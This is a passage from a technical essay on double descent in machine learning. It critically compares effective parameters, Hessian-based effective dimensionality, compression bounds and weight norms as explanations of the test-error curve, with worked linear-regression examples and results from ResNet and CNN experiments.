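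So the 2023 result extends to at least some networks that are free to learn features. However, the weights $\hat s_i$ depend only on the inputs in linear regression, while in a network that learns features they also depend on the labels, so the sum of their squares no longer gives the exact variance due to label noise. The same is true of trees, as Curth and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which probably takes too much computation for very large networks.

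### Effective dimensionality

Wilson prefers a measure based on how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

for some constant $\alpha>0$. A direction in which the loss curves steeply counts as almost 1, and a flat one as almost 0. The sum is roughly the number of parameters that the data have pinned down. With eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, it is 1.99.

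The evidence from networks comes from Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were wide enough to reach low training loss, effective dimensionality and test loss fell together as width increased. They also trained CNNs across a grid of widths and depths. Among those with low training loss, effective dimensionality followed test loss, and wide, shallow networks had high values of both. This second result is more persuasive because many quantities could happen to fall with test loss when only width varies.

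Wilson holds that the same explanation applies to linear models. As the number of parameters grows past the threshold, flat solutions take up more of the space, training finds them more easily, and effective dimensionality falls. Wilson plots this for a regression in which every feature is the label plus independent noise.

This argument has problems in linear regression with squared loss, where the Hessian is $X^\top X$ whatever the weights are. In the earlier example with one data point, the good fit (−0.3, 0.9) and the poor fit (2.7, 1.9) are equally flat, so flatness can't be why gradient descent from zero finds the good one. Effective dimensionality also can't fall as the model grows if the features and $\alpha$ keep their scale. The non-zero eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are those of $XX^\top$, and a new feature adds a matrix to $XX^\top$ that can't lower them. A falling curve therefore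 requires rescaling the features or $\alpha$ as the model grows. Curth and colleagues make the related objection that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, which is the case without a penalty, effective dimensionality stays at $n$ everywhere past the threshold.

For Gaussian regression with 100 examples and $\alpha=1$, the measures compare as follows. The last column uses the standard approximation for large random matrices.

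| Parameters | Error from noise | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 50 | 102 | 49 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 90 | 1,000 | 85 |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 100 | 1,111 | 94 |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 100 | 11 | 99.9 |

A network's Hessian changes with its weights, so the network's effective dimensionality can fall. Effective dimensionality may well be useful for a ResNet18, but it doesn't provide a single explanation for both models.

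Effective dimensionality also depends on the network's parametrisation. In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. At an exact fit with $x=1$, the non-zero eigenvalue is $a^2+b^2$, so the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parametrisation.

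### Compression

Wilson's more formal argument uses file size. Suppose one can store a trained classifier in $C$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training examples and a model stored in 1,000 bytes, test error is at most 24 percentage points above training error, with 95% probability. For a model with a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the bound is about 1,490 points, which is too large to be useful. Large networks get useful bounds only because they compress well. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to be at most 16.6%. Larger networks in the second descent can be more compressible, so their bounds can also be tighter.

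The bound is guaranteed to hold and can be computed without test data, but it is only an upper limit on error. A small file proves that error is low, but error can also be low when the file is large, so the bound can't establish why there is a peak. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks compress better. Until someone answers it, compressibility can't fully explain the second descent.

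Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, use compression differently. A model that gives an outcome probability $q$ can encode it in about $-\log q$ units, so excess test loss is the extra code length from using the wrong probabilities. They prove that the excess loss of a maximum-likelihood fit is at most the sum of four terms:

- the change in excess loss if the data came from the model's closest approximation to the truth instead of the truth itself;
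- the worst-case loss of the best possible predictor that doesn't know the right parameters;
- the cost of choosing a particular prior, meaning a probability for each parameter setting before seeing data;
- the worst-case extra loss from using one fitted model instead of a Bayesian average over all parameter settings.

The second term cannot fall when the larger class of models contains the smaller one, so any second descent in the bound must come from the other terms. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that it comes from the last term.

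They tested this with CNNs of different widths on CIFAR-10, comparing ordinary SGD with an approximate Bayesian average. For the average, they added noise to the training steps so that the network kept moving between plausible settings, then averaged the predictions from eight such runs. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, the SGD networks' test loss peaked near the threshold and the average's did not. With every label random, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of one in ten, for a loss of $\ln 10=2.303$. This also makes the first term zero. At width 14, the average had a loss of 2.303, while the SGD networks had a loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions about random labels.

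We would expect this from linear theory. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the Bayesian average in linear regression is ridge regression. If the prior variance of each weight is $\|\beta\|^2/d$, the penalty is $d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, the same penalty that Nakkiran and colleagues proved removes the peak.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the prior acts like weight decay, which the SGD networks didn't have, and the added noise may prevent an exact fit. Averaging ordinary SGD networks gives a cleaner comparison. With 20% random labels, the test error of averages of 32 or more networks fell steadily with width. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but didn't remove it. Cheng and Spiegel acknowledge that they didn't estimate the last three terms of the bound or show that their sampler had converged.

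### Do these measures predict anything?

Most of these measures are available only after training, so they may describe the curve without predicting it. This is partly true of effective parameters. In linear regression with fixed inputs, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the prediction at $x_0$ a variance of $\sigma^2\|\hat s(x_0)\|^2$. The effective number of parameters on new inputs is therefore the error from noise multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$, as the table shows. Where noise dominates, plotting error against this number is close to plotting error against itself, so the double descent has to disappear.

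But calculating the effective number of parameters doesn't require the test labels, and in linear regression it doesn't require any labels, so one could use the inputs alone to forecast the noise part of the curve. Curth and colleagues tried a modest version of this with boosting on MNIST. They combined six tree sizes with seven learning rates and kept the models that fitted their training data. The model with the lowest effective number of parameters on the test inputs also had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that didn't fit its training data, which they had chosen using the test results. They call this evidence anecdotal.

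The effective number of parameters is not a reliable general measure of model size, because it ignores how much signal the model loses. In Kasy's example, the model with 10,000 parameters has an effective number of about 1 and an error of 3.97, while the model with 200 parameters has an effective number of 101 and an error of 3.01. Setting every weight to zero gives the lowest possible effective number, even though the model then captures no signal.

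The norm of the weights has a similar weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) plot error against the norm for linear and random-features models in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. The double descent disappears, but the curve doubles back, so a small model and a large one can have the same norm and different errors. They report that the large model then does better. In Kasy's example, the small model does better. Models with 41 and 150 parameters both have an average squared norm of 4.71, but their errors are 0.71 and 3.37 respectively. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the norm is the best measure of complexity.

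Effective dimensionality passes part of the test, since Maddox and colleagues computed it from training data alone and it ranked networks of different shapes. But it can only be computed after training each network, so it can't be used to predict which widths will do badly. The plain parameter count did better at this in the 2018 experiments, where the location of the peak for two-layer networks could be predicted before any training by multiplying the number of examples by the number of outputs.
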